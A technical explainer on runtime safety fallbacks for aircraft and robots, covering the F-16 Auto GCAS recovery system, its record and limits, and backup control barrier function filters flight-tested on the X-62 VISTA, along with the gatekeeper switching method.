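A simple model shows how much height a recovery needs. Suppose the aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ and a constant speed $V$, and pulls $n$ G. Its path bends upwards at the rate $g(n-\cos\gamma)/V$, and adding up the height it loses before it is level gives

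$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

At 200 m/s (about 390 knots) in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses 288 m of altitude during a 5-G pull. It loses more while rolling upright and building up the pull. *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (The Aviationist, 2015), a flight surgeon's account of a demonstration, reports that the pull built up at 4 G per second. That buildup adds about 65 m, and a one-second roll would add another 141 m. The recovery must therefore start just under 500 m (about 1,600 ft) above the ground, 3.5 seconds before the aircraft would hit it.

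An F-16 can pull harder than this. At 9 G, the pull itself would use only 147 m of height, so the gentler manoeuvre leaves the pilot about 140 m less height in which to fly freely. The choice follows from the system's requirements.

### Why the recovery starts so late

Shapiro lists three requirements, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
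2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation. The system may act only when a collision would otherwise follow.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing ground collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the requirements. An F-16 spends nearly all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, so a system that made even a small fraction of that time more dangerous could kill more pilots than it saved. The second requirement matters because the pilot can override the system. If it often took control during ordinary low flying, pilots would have good reason to leave it off.

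Warnings cannot meet the second requirement as well as an automatic recovery can, because a warning has to leave the pilot time to react. In the model above, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s with its wings level in a 10-degree descent needs about 30 m of height for an automatic recovery. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react must sound at about 100 m. Pilots training at low altitude would often hear it on passes they had fully under control, and it wouldn't help a pilot who was unconscious.

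The version tested in the 1990s could also fly the aircraft clear automatically, but its margin was adjustable. According to FlightGlobal, the pilot chose a minimum height above the terrain for the mission and received a warning when the predicted path fell below it. A higher minimum would have left more room for error but caused more needless alarms. The system now in service acts only when the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

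Late activation also makes unnecessary interventions rare, because almost every path the system interrupts would have ended in a crash. But when the system takes over, the pilot goes abruptly from full control to none. In 2024, researchers flight-tested a filter that blends in the recovery gradually.

### A save over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied air force was practising combat manoeuvres over Arizona with an instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, in a second F-16. The student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G, flying at over 400 knots, and his aircraft fell into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues and Shapiro give the altitudes:

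| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 ft | The student passes out and the dive begins |
| 12,500 ft | O'Sullivan radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 ft | O'Sullivan repeats the call, just after an automatic voice warning of "altitude, altitude" |
| 9,000 ft | O'Sullivan calls a third time, and Auto GCAS starts the recovery at about the same moment |
| About 8,000 ft | The voice warning changes to "pull up" |
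| Under 4,400 ft | The aircraft reaches its lowest point |

The aircraft fell from 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 ft per second. That is about twice the rate of descent in the 45-degree example, and the recovery took about three times as much height. According to Shapiro, the student was less than four seconds from death. The aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

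The student did not respond to the instructor's first two calls or to the first automatic warning. He told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled up. Auto GCAS was already flying the recovery by then. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* adds that his pull made the recovery tighter than the system would have flown alone. O'Sullivan could not tell from his cockpit whether the student or Auto GCAS had saved the aircraft. He found out after landing, from the recording of the student's head-up display.

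### Tests and record

According to Shapiro, the development tests ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real ones, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The one-in-a-billion standard for airliners, which this result falls far short of, is too harsh a comparison because a pilot is no worse off when Auto GCAS fails to act than in an aircraft without it. An unnecessary recovery at a bad moment is the failure that could cause harm, and there is less published evidence about it. Doby says that further tests between 2011 and 2014 used realistic missions and found a "low probability of mission interference", but gives no figure.

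The Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in September 2014, and more than 600 aircraft now have it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, gives the highest published count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, but both counts exceed the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots that the laboratory reported after a save in July 2020.

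Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona case, the student woke before the recovery was over, and only the recording showed that the system had acted first. Still, the number of lives saved has already passed the Air Force's 2016 forecast, which was that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service.

Forecasts of the share of these crashes that the system would prevent have been less modest: 95% in the 1990s, 90% in Doby's announcement and 98% on the laboratory's page. Confirming any of these figures would require a count of the saves and a matching count of the crashes that still happened. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, says that the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the main US versions of the F-16. His testimony is strong, but the laboratory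 developed the system.

### Where the protection stops

On 1 December 2014, a few months after the first installations, an F-16 with Auto GCAS flew into flat ground in the Middle East, killing its pilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the system was off because the landing gear handle was down. The Aviationist cited the crash more generally as a sign that the system could not prevent every such accident.

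The pilot was returning to base before dawn with a wingman whose landing gear had malfunctioned. The night was extremely dark, and he had lowered his own gear early in the approach. He passed 3,000 ft above sea level with the throttle near idle, descending at about 2,700 ft per minute. The ground was at 1,680 ft. Sixteen seconds before impact, at 2,300 ft, he turned towards the runway, which was about ten nautical miles away. Six seconds before impact, he radioed his wingman to ask about the landing guidance signal. He pulled up hard in the last second, but it was too late to avoid the ground.

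Lowering the gear had also silenced the spoken altitude warnings. The only remaining alert was a flashing "AL 2000" in a corner of the head-up display. The investigators found that every ground-avoidance system had worked as intended.

Auto GCAS exists to prevent this kind of accident, but it cannot simply stay on in the phase of flight where this one happened. An aircraft must descend to the ground to land, so an unmodified check would pull it up short of every runway. The gear handle is a convenient sign that the pilot means to land, but it doesn't show where. A better rule would have to distinguish a descent to a runway from a descent to the desert ten miles before it, which requires more information than a terrain map and the position of the gear handle. The Aviationist also expects the system to end accidental gear-up landings, because it treats the runway as terrain when the handle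 is up.

The recovery also depends on engine thrust, which Auto GCAS cannot control. If the throttle is at idle, a climbing aircraft soon loses speed, and the maximum lift its wings can produce falls with the square of its speed. An aircraft that can pull at most 5 G at 250 knots can pull only 3.2 G at 200 knots. In other situations, the best recovery would need less power. The Aviationist reports that when the throttle setting prevents a recovery, the system can only notify the pilot, which does not help if the pilot is unconscious.

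Errors in the map or the GPS position are harder to notice. In the shallow descent described earlier, the recovery takes about 30 m of altitude, so a map that places a ridge 30 m too low could make a fatal path look safe. Engineers can add a buffer for such errors, but every extra metre makes the system act earlier and brings back some of the interference they wanted to avoid.

The pilot's override is an exception to the theorem, in which the fallback acts whenever the check fails, whatever the primary controller commands. A disoriented pilot who feels sure that the aircraft is level could overrule a correct recovery. But a pilot who can see that the map is wrong needs a way to stop an incorrect recovery. The F-16's designers trusted an alert pilot over the computer, and relied on the computer mainly for times when the pilot is not making any judgement. In many automated cars, a person is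 instead the fallback for the software.

Finally, the aircraft's computers must be working and able to move its control surfaces. Engineers could add Auto GCAS to later F-16s largely through software, because those jets already had digital flight controls. Older versions have analogue controls and need new hardware. TVBS reported that Taiwan's F-16s still had analogue controls when one disappeared on a training flight in January 2026. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan expects its system to be fully operational by 2028. Taiwan's air force has said a computer failure may have caused the January crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it would have relied on the same aircraft's electronics.

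### Why open air makes a good fallback

The F-16 has a more dependable escape than most machines. The ground does not move, so engineers can map it years in advance, and the system can predict its position without assuming how anyone will behave. The danger lies in one general direction, so a single manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up, works from almost any attitude if there is enough height and speed. The aircraft does not have to stop or find a clear place to wait. After the recovery there is usually a conscious pilot and plenty of fuel, so the system does not have to plan the rest of the flight.

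The F-35 is a test of this explanation because it has different flight controls but flies above the same terrain. The same approach carried over to it. Lockheed Martin and the F-35 programme office finished flight tests in 2018, and the system entered service in 2019.

Auto GCAS compares its recovery path only with the terrain, so it would not detect another fighter in the way. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin therefore developed Auto ICAS, a combined system that also avoids mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain because another aircraft may turn at any moment, and the best escape for one depends on what the other does. Auto ICAS handles this by having the aircraft exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes by radio and coordinate their manoeuvres.

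The laboratory demonstrated the combined system in flight in 2017. Several years later, it said Auto ICAS was ready for service except that it still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operational use. It expected the F-35 version to have the same problem. The US Defense Department projected that the combined system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots across the two fleets by 2040.

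## Backup control barrier functions, tested on a fighter jet

Simplex and Auto GCAS both switch abruptly from the primary controller to the fallback. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler safety filter, which changes the primary controller's command only slightly at first and more as the safety margin shrinks.

The function, written $h$, measures that margin. Like a barrier certificate, it must be negative in every unsafe state, but it is not tied to one particular fallback. It requires only that in every state with $h \ge 0$ the machine has some permitted command $u$ for which

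$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive gain that engineers choose. With a gain of 1 per second, a machine with a 10 m margin may lose it at no more than 10 m/s, and a machine with a 1 m margin at no more than 1 m/s. A margin that obeys this rule never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so it never becomes negative.

The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the primary controller's command $u_p$:

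$$\min_{u \in U}\ \|u-u_p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the brakes or engines can carry out. This is a *quadratic program*, a squared quantity to minimise under linear constraints, and standard software can solve a small one in about a millisecond. If $u_p$ already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it alone.

For the cart facing a wall, the spare distance $h = d - v^2/8$ is a control barrier function. When the cart accelerates at $a$, its spare distance changes at the rate $-v - va/4$, so with a gain of 1 the constraint becomes

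$$a \le 4\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s this limit is $4(h/20 - 1)$. A cart 80 m from the wall has 30 m to spare and may accelerate at the motor's full 2 m/s². At 70 m the limit is 0, so the cart may hold its speed but not increase it. At 60 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 m it must brake at its full 4 m/s².

Suppose the primary controller holds 20 m/s, starting 70 m from the wall. The filter begins to brake immediately but gently, reaching 2.4 m/s² after one second and 3.3 m/s² after two. The cart is almost at rest after about 6.2 seconds, 4 cm from the wall. A filter that switches at the last moment would let the cart run on for another second and then brake at 4 m/s² for five, stopping it after 6.0 seconds. The gradual filter takes about a fifth of a second longer and spares the passengers a jolt, but it starts to interfere 20 m earlier. A higher gain delays the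 braking and makes it build up much faster. With a gain of 5, the limit reaches zero at 54 m instead of 70.

### Why limited brakes make the function hard to find

The cart's function came from the stopping-distance formula. Someone without that formula could not simply use the distance $d$, even though $d \ge 0$ defines the safe set. Distance changes at the rate $-v$ regardless of the current braking, so the constraint would contain no command for the filter to adjust. It would also detect the danger too late. With a gain of 1, a cart at 20 m/s satisfies $\dot d \ge -d$ until it is 20 m from the wall, but it needs 50 m to stop.

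This would not matter if the cart had unlimited braking force, because it could stop instantly at any distance. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) note in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial on the method, that some designs assume unlimited braking. Others assume that the filter can set a robot's velocity directly, which also takes unlimited force. Such filters can work at low speed after careful tuning, but the quadratic program may have no solution in untested situations.

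A valid function has to allow for how slowly the machine responds, and few machines have a formula that does this. Engineers can compute the largest possible set of safe states by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation over a grid of states. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and $10^{16}$ for eight. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five variables. Engineers can instead search for a polynomial that meets the conditions, which works for up to about eight or ten variables.

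### Using the fallback to define the function

Gurriet and colleagues published a theorem in 2018 that makes the search unnecessary. A simple fallback controller and a small terminal set are usually easy to find, and together they define a control barrier function that a computer can evaluate while the system runs.

Let $c(x)$ be a function that is nonnegative exactly in the safe set, such as the cart's distance from the wall, and let $b(x)$ be one that is nonnegative exactly in the terminal set. Let $\varphi(\tau;x)$ be the state that the fallback would reach $\tau$ seconds after taking over in state $x$, and let $H$ be the fallback horizon. The computer simulates that path and takes the smallest margin it finds:

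$$h(x) = \min\left\{\ \min_{0 \le \tau \le H} c\big(\varphi(\tau;x)\big),\ \ b\big(\varphi(H;x)\big)\right\}.$$

The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the *implicit safe set*, which for a machine without disturbances is the set $R_H$ from the simulated switching check. It is called implicit because nobody lists its members or writes a formula for its boundary. For the braking cart, the distance along the path is smallest where the cart stops, at $d - v^2/8$, so the simulation gives the same value as the formula.

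*The implicit safe set is invariant under the fallback.* Suppose $h(x) \ge 0$. Let the fallback run for $s$ seconds, and call the state it reaches $y$. The fallback's path from $y$ is the rest of its path from $x$, continued for $s$ more seconds. The rest of the old path is safe and ends in the terminal set. The continuation stays in the terminal set, which is invariant and lies inside the safe set. So the path from $y$ is also safe for $H$ seconds and ends in the terminal set, which means that $h(y) \ge 0$. ∎

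The fallback could therefore keep the machine in this set by itself. The filter searches for commands that also do so but are closer to the primary controller's, so it must calculate how each command would change $h$. Because $h$ is a minimum, its rate of change may be undefined when the lowest point jumps from one part of the path to another. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the constraint to every point on the path separately.

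Suppose the machine moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, and let $k(x)$ be the fallback's command. Using $u$ instead of $k(x)$ pushes the present state off the fallback's path at the rate $g(x)(u - k(x))$. To find the effect on the state $\tau$ seconds ahead, the computer multiplies by the *sensitivity matrix* $\Phi(\tau) = \partial\varphi(\tau;x)/\partial x$, which gives the change in the predicted state for a small change in the present one. The filter then solves

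$$\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_p\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla c\big(\varphi(\tau;x)\big)\cdot\Phi(\tau)\,g(x)\,\big(u-k(x)\big) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, c\big(\varphi(\tau;x)\big)$$

for all $\tau$ from 0 to $H$, with a similar constraint that keeps the end of the path in the terminal set. The sensitivity matrix comes from a second simulation alongside the first, $\dot\Phi = A(\tau)\Phi$ with $\Phi(0)$ the identity matrix, where $A(\tau)$ contains the derivatives of the fallback's motion at each point of the path.

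If a cart moving at 20 m/s were going 1 m/s faster, it would stop about 5 m closer to the wall, so the relevant sensitivity is $-5$. Accelerating at $a$ instead of braking at 4 m/s² uses up spare distance at a rate of $5(a+4)$. The constraint $-5(a+4) \ge -h$ gives $a \le 4(h/20-1)$, the same limit as before.

The fallback's own command always satisfies the constraints along the path, because $u = k(x)$ makes the left side zero and the right side is never positive. With a suitable gain, it also satisfies the terminal constraint. The program therefore has a solution everywhere in the implicit safe set, which a hand-picked function does not guarantee. As Kim and colleagues point out, the fallback is used only to build the constraints, and the machine may never perform the fallback manoeuvre.

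Chen and colleagues tested how cautious the resulting set is by comparing methods on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. This problem is small enough that solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives nearly the largest possible set. A mild fallback that kept the car moving gave a smaller set than this, though still larger than the polynomial method's. A fallback that steered harder and slowed the car to a stop gave a set almost identical to the Hamilton-Jacobi one.

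The backup method shifts computation from design time to run time. For the three-variable car, the Hamilton-Jacobi method took 37 seconds in advance and then 0.5 ms per decision, while the backup method needed no advance computation but took about 5 ms per decision. For a quadrotor with 16 variables, far more than either alternative can handle, the backup method took about 33 ms per decision, or about 30 decisions a second. Most of that time was spent solving the quadratic program, which has a constraint for every sampled point of the path. As with the simulated switching check, engineers must also allow for what can happen between those points.

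### Fourteen tests on the X-62

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a version of this filter, named Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing autonomous flight software (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. A human pilot was the primary controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. To their knowledge, nobody had flown a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

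Their model describes the aircraft with eight variables: roll, pitch, heading, two position coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The load factor, which the pilot feels as g-force, is lift divided by weight. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass that always flies in the direction its nose points, through still air. The filter commands the roll rate and load factor, and the modeled aircraft follows each command with a simple lag.

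The fallback is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area, and staying level keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. A level turn at bank angle $\phi$ and speed $V$ requires a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$ and has a radius of $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the pilot feels 2 g, the radius is 2.35 km and the half-circle takes 37 seconds, so the fallback horizon is several times longer than an Auto GCAS recovery.

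For eight variables, the sensitivity matrix has 64 entries, and calculating them along such a path would have been expensive. Singletary and colleagues did without it. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_p + \lambda\,k(x), \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}.$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. As the margin shrinks, $\lambda$ rises smoothly to 1 at $h=0$, the boundary of the implicit safe set. The fallback therefore has full control there, and it keeps the aircraft inside the set. The constant $\beta$ determines how early the mixing starts. If the cart's primary controller commanded full acceleration, a $\beta$ of 0.1 per metre would switch the mixed command from acceleration to braking at 11 m of spare distance, whatever the cart's speed.

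In the altitude test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 ft. The pilot started just under 21,000 ft and tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither limit. $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and $\lambda$ dropped back towards zero as soon as the pilot steered away from a limit.

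The next test used a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. The pilot flew straight at it, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the fence. For about 25 seconds, the pilot then kept trying aggressively to roll towards the fence, and the filter, with $\lambda$ close to 1, cancelled nearly all of each command.

The hardest tests combined the fence, a floor and a load factor limit of 4 g. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, where level flight takes 3.9 g, and turned it parallel to the fence. The pilot turned away, regained control, then flew aggressively back toward the fence with the nose down. The filter turned the aircraft aside again. When the pilot pulled back hard on the stick at the floor, the filter allowed the pull-up but capped the commanded load factor at 4 g. In another test, the pilot kept making similar aggressive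 maneuvers against the limits for ten minutes.

The aircraft stayed within every altitude limit and fence, but its load factor overshot the limit by fractions of a g. For this limit, the filter only capped the command instead of using the barrier function, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow with a simple lag and never overshoot. The real control system is more complicated. A lower cap would have left room for the overshoot.

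Two other faults came from the blending. The filter began to act fairly far above the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As the aircraft neared the floor, $\lambda$ rose and the fallback pushed it up. As the margin grew, the pilot regained authority and pushed down again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less authority near the limit, but they chose not to.

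These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. If the 14 test points were a fair sample of real encounters, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in five, with 95% confidence. Auto GCAS had more than a hundred times as many test recoveries. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software, so tests by a group without that interest would strengthen the evidence.

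### What the proof covers

The proof shows that a point mass in still air stays within its limits. Suppose the aircraft flies at 200 m/s towards a fence with a 20 m/s tailwind. A turn at 60 degrees of bank needs 2.35 km in still air, but the wind would carry the aircraft about 380 m farther before it started to move away from the fence. If the turn began at the last moment the model allows, the aircraft would cross the fence. In practice the blending begins the turn earlier, but nobody has proved that this buffer is always large enough.

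The model also has no equation for airspeed, yet the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack to address this. They also argue that simplified models are standard in aircraft control, and cite theoretical work showing that a filter built on a simple model can still protect the full system. That work supports their approach, but it requires a bound on how far the aircraft can depart from the model, which for VISTA would have to include the effect of wind.

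The theorem also requires the terminal set to be invariant. Singletary and colleagues give the example of the set of states in which the turn is complete, which depends only on heading. This is reasonable beside a single straight fence, because an aircraft flying directly away from the fence will never reach it. The flight tests used straight fences. Inside a closed fence, however, an aircraft flying away from one side is approaching another. In a box 20 km wide, an aircraft that has just turned away from one side at 200 m/s reaches the opposite side in less than 100 seconds. The set is then not invariant, so the theorem does not apply.

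The filter would normally command another turn before the aircraft got there, much as Auto GCAS repeats its recovery. But this works only if the aircraft always has room for the next turn, and checking the heading alone does not establish that it does.

A better terminal set for a closed fence is a circle that fits inside it. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) use the same eight-variable model with a fallback that keeps circling. Their terminal set contains level circles whose centres are more than one turning radius from the fence, and they prove it is invariant. They treat one straight fence, but the same condition can apply to every side of a box. With a turning radius of 2.35 km, the box must be more than 4.7 km wide.

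Even this proof depends on still air. An aircraft that holds a constant bank flies a circle relative to the air, so a 20 m/s wind carries the circle 1.2 km downwind every minute. The fallback would have to vary the aircraft's bank to keep circling over the same ground.

### Reducing the calculation without the bouncing

Van Wijk and colleagues also developed a compromise between the quadratic program and the VISTA blend. It still mixes two commands, but it calculates the smallest fallback share $\lambda$ that satisfies the safety constraints instead of taking it from a hand-tuned curve. Because $\lambda$ is the only unknown, each constraint sets a minimum value for it, and the filter uses the largest of these minimums. This requires no optimisation software, which may also make the filter easier to certify for aircraft.

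If the cart's primary controller outputs 2 m/s² at 60 m, the mixed command is $2 - 6\lambda$. The limit there is $-2$, so $\lambda = 2/3$. The quadratic program gives the same command of $-2$ m/s², because the cart has only one command to adjust.

The method still needs sensitivities, but only in the two directions in which the pilot's command and the fallback's command would move the aircraft, which reduces the number of equations from 72 to 24. In a simulated flight at a fence, the aircraft rolled back and forth with the hand-tuned blend but flew smoothly along the fence with the calculated one. The drawback is that the filter blends every command in the same proportion, so if only the roll is dangerous, it overrides the pilot's pull on the stick just as much.

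### Allowing for what the model gets wrong

In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) address fixed but unknown quantities such as mass and drag. Engineers supply a range for each quantity. As the machine moves, an estimator narrows the range and keeps a guaranteed bound on its remaining error. The filter simulates the fallback with the current estimates, calculates how far the true path could differ from the simulated one, and subtracts the effect of that difference from every safety margin.

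They simulated a quadrotor that had to approach a wall without dropping below a minimum height. The true quadrotor was about 59% heavier than the model. An ordinary backup filter intervened too late and the quadrotor sank below the limit, but the robust filter kept it above. The same extra weight would reduce the cart's braking from 4 to about 2.5 m/s² and lengthen its stopping distance from 50 m to 80 m, so a filter that began to brake at 70 m would be too late.

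The bound on the path can be very cautious, as Daş and colleagues acknowledge. If $L$ limits how quickly nearby paths can separate and $\delta$ limits the error in the machine's rate of motion, their general bound after $\tau$ seconds is $\delta(e^{L\tau}-1)/L$ when both are constant. For the cart, $L$ is 1 per second. The unmodelled acceleration of 0.5 m/s² from the opening example shifts the cart by 6.25 m in five seconds, but the bound is 74 m. Better knowledge of the machine tightens the bound, and so does a shorter fallback horizon, which has a large effect because the bound grows exponentially with time.

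Subtracting these allowances leaves a smaller set that, unlike the set in the original method, may not be invariant under the fallback, so the quadratic program may have no solution. In that case, Daş and colleagues replace the filter's gradual intervention with an abrupt switch to the fallback. The switch is safe because they require the fallback to work for every mass and drag in the assumed range, and the state is still in the true implicit safe set.

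Their method does not cover wind that changes from moment to moment. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses such disturbances, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the machine's estimate of its own state.

### Enlarging a small terminal set

If the cart's computer could simulate only two seconds of braking, a terminal set containing only states at rest would limit the cart to 8 m/s. When a longer horizon is impractical, engineers can enlarge the terminal set instead.

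Designers need a valid terminal set before they can enlarge it. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, observe that designers have mostly relied on physical intuition and have not always verified that their terminal sets are invariant. Their procedure is much like the one used to find the ellipse for the slider on a rail. They design a fallback that cancels the machine's nonlinear behaviour near a steady state, find an invariant ellipse for the linear motion that remains, and shrink it until the fallback never needs more force than the machine can produce.

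They developed the procedure for a car braking with ice under the wheels on one side. Full braking would make the car spin, while equal braking on both sides would lengthen the stopping distance. Their filter lets the car rotate a little, within a fixed limit, so the wheels with good grip can brake harder. The procedure requires a steady state in which the brakes have force in reserve, so the driver must not change the steering quickly.

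In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) enlarge a small valid set before the machine runs. A program searches for a polynomial that describes a larger region and a controller that steers the machine from there into the original set. It proves each condition by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The machine's equations must be polynomials or be closely approximated by them, and the search may not find the largest possible region.

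In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) enlarge the set while the machine is running. Whenever the computer has verified a fallback path, it can store a chain of overlapping regions along it. Each region leads into the next, and the last leads into the terminal set. Later simulations may end in any stored region, because the rest of the path to the terminal set has already been verified.

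With a two-second horizon, the controller of a cart moving at 20 m/s, 50 m from the wall, could simulate braking only until the cart had slowed to 12 m/s with 18 m left. The check would pass if an earlier run had established that the cart can stop from there. The stored regions need some width, since no later path will match an earlier one exactly. They must widen where neighbouring fallback paths spread apart, and may narrow where the paths converge. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method needed.

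The proof assumes that the safe set does not change. If a new obstacle appeared in a stored region, the computer would have to discard that region and every chain that passes through it.

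## How often the fallback check blocks safe actions

The checks and filters described so far test a command by whether the fallback would work if it took over now or one control period from now. They do not test whether the primary controller's own plan is safe, so they can block a plan that would have caused no harm.

Suppose the cart is rolling at 20 m/s towards a level crossing that is 10 m wide and whose near edge is 51 m away. No train is due for the next ten seconds, so the cart may drive across, but it must not stop on the crossing. The fallback is still full braking, which takes 50 m. If the cart holds its speed for one more period of 0.1 s and then brakes, it stops 52 m ahead, a metre onto the crossing, so the check fails and the cart brakes. But if it held its speed for 0.6 s before braking, it would stop 62 m ahead, a metre past the far edge.

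Under this check, the cart never gets across. Its stopping point would have to move the full 10 m in a single period, but at 20 m/s it can move only about 3 m.

Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". They measure conservatism as the share of control steps on which a filter leaves the primary controller's command unchanged. A primary controller that often issues unsafe commands needs more interventions than one that rarely does, so this share is useful for comparing filters only when they run with the same primary controller on the same task.

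### Searching for a later switch

Bastani calls the check described earlier *model predictive shielding*. It simulates one period of the primary controller's command, followed by the fallback.

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, proposed searching for the time at which to switch instead of fixing it at one period. Their algorithm needs the primary controller's plan for the next $T_H$ seconds, and works like this:

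1. It builds a candidate path that follows the plan for $T$ seconds and then the fallback until the fallback horizon ends. It starts with $T = T_H$ and tries shorter times in turn.
2. It stores the first candidate that stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the terminal set.
3. If no candidate passes, it keeps the path it stored last time.
4. The machine follows the stored path until the next search.

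At any time, the stored path is safe indefinitely, so the safety proof is the same as for Black-Box Simplex. Agrawal and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated firefighting mission and on a real quadrotor that detected obstacles as it flew.

Step 3 matters on the level crossing because, once the cart has held its speed for 0.3 s, braking immediately would leave it on the rails. It has to finish its stored path instead. Kim and colleagues' version applies the fallback as soon as a new search finds nothing. This is harmless if the primary controller behaves exactly as predicted, because the rest of the old path then passes the new search. But if the primary controller produces a different plan halfway through, only the original rule protects the cart.

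*Gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts.* Let $V(T)$ be the set of states from which the primary controller can act for $T$ seconds and the fallback can then bring the machine safely to the terminal set. With a control period of $\Delta$, the two methods let the primary controller act in the sets

$$A_{\text{shield}} = V(\Delta), \qquad A_{\text{gate}} = \bigcup_{0 < T \le T_H} V(T).$$

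If $T_H \ge \Delta$, then $V(\Delta)$ is one of the sets in the union, so $A_{\text{shield}} \subseteq A_{\text{gate}}$. ∎

The cart at the crossing is in $A_{\text{gate}}$ but not in $A_{\text{shield}}$. The advantage disappears if $T_H$ is less than 0.6 s, or if the obstacle is a wall, because waiting never makes braking easier. A cart holding 20 m/s passes both checks from 52 m.

The relation to backup control barrier functions, which adjust the command gradually, is weaker. Suppose a barrier filter does not change the primary controller's commands in some state or in any nearby state of the implicit safe set. For a short time the machine then moves as the primary controller directs, and the filter's guarantee implies that it stays in the implicit safe set. The fallback works from wherever the machine arrives, so gatekeeper also accepts the original state. The argument fails at the edge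 of the region where the filter is inactive, because the filter may intervene immediately. Even where the argument holds, it shows only that some switching time works, and that time may be shorter than the shortest one a real program tries.

A later paper puts a bound on how much performance the search can lose. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, assign a cost $L$ to each moment at which the machine departs from the primary controller's plan. The accepted path follows the plan exactly until the switch at time $t_s$, so it costs nothing up to then. No path can cost less than zero, so the best possible safe path over a planning window that ends at $t_{\text{end}}$ is better by at most

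$$\int_{t_s}^{t_{\text{end}}} L\,dt.$$

With a 10 s window, a switch after 6 s, and $L$ equal to 1 whenever the machine is off the plan, even a perfect planner could avoid at most 4 s of deviation. The computer can calculate this figure while the machine runs, and a persistently large value suggests the fallback may be poor.

Gatekeeper was tested on a simulated formation of three aircraft flying among 24 zones covered by weapons. The aircraft could not stop, so the fallback was to join the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe. Safety was therefore guaranteed only until the end of that path. Gatekeeper needed 3.6 seconds of computation for the whole flight and kept every aircraft out of the zones. A general-purpose optimiser took 303 seconds, and its aircraft entered some of the zones. Both methods followed the desired paths about equally closely.

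### The hallway and the highway

Kim and colleagues compared all three methods in two simulations in April 2026. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it repeatedly at 3 m/s, and the only shelter on the way was a pocket in the side wall. The fallback was to drive to the pocket and wait.

In the second, a car travelled at 10 m/s in a clear lane of a five-lane highway. Its fallback was to move to an empty designated lane farther over, but the lane next to the car contained a moving vehicle.

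| | Barrier filter | Shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps under primary control | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
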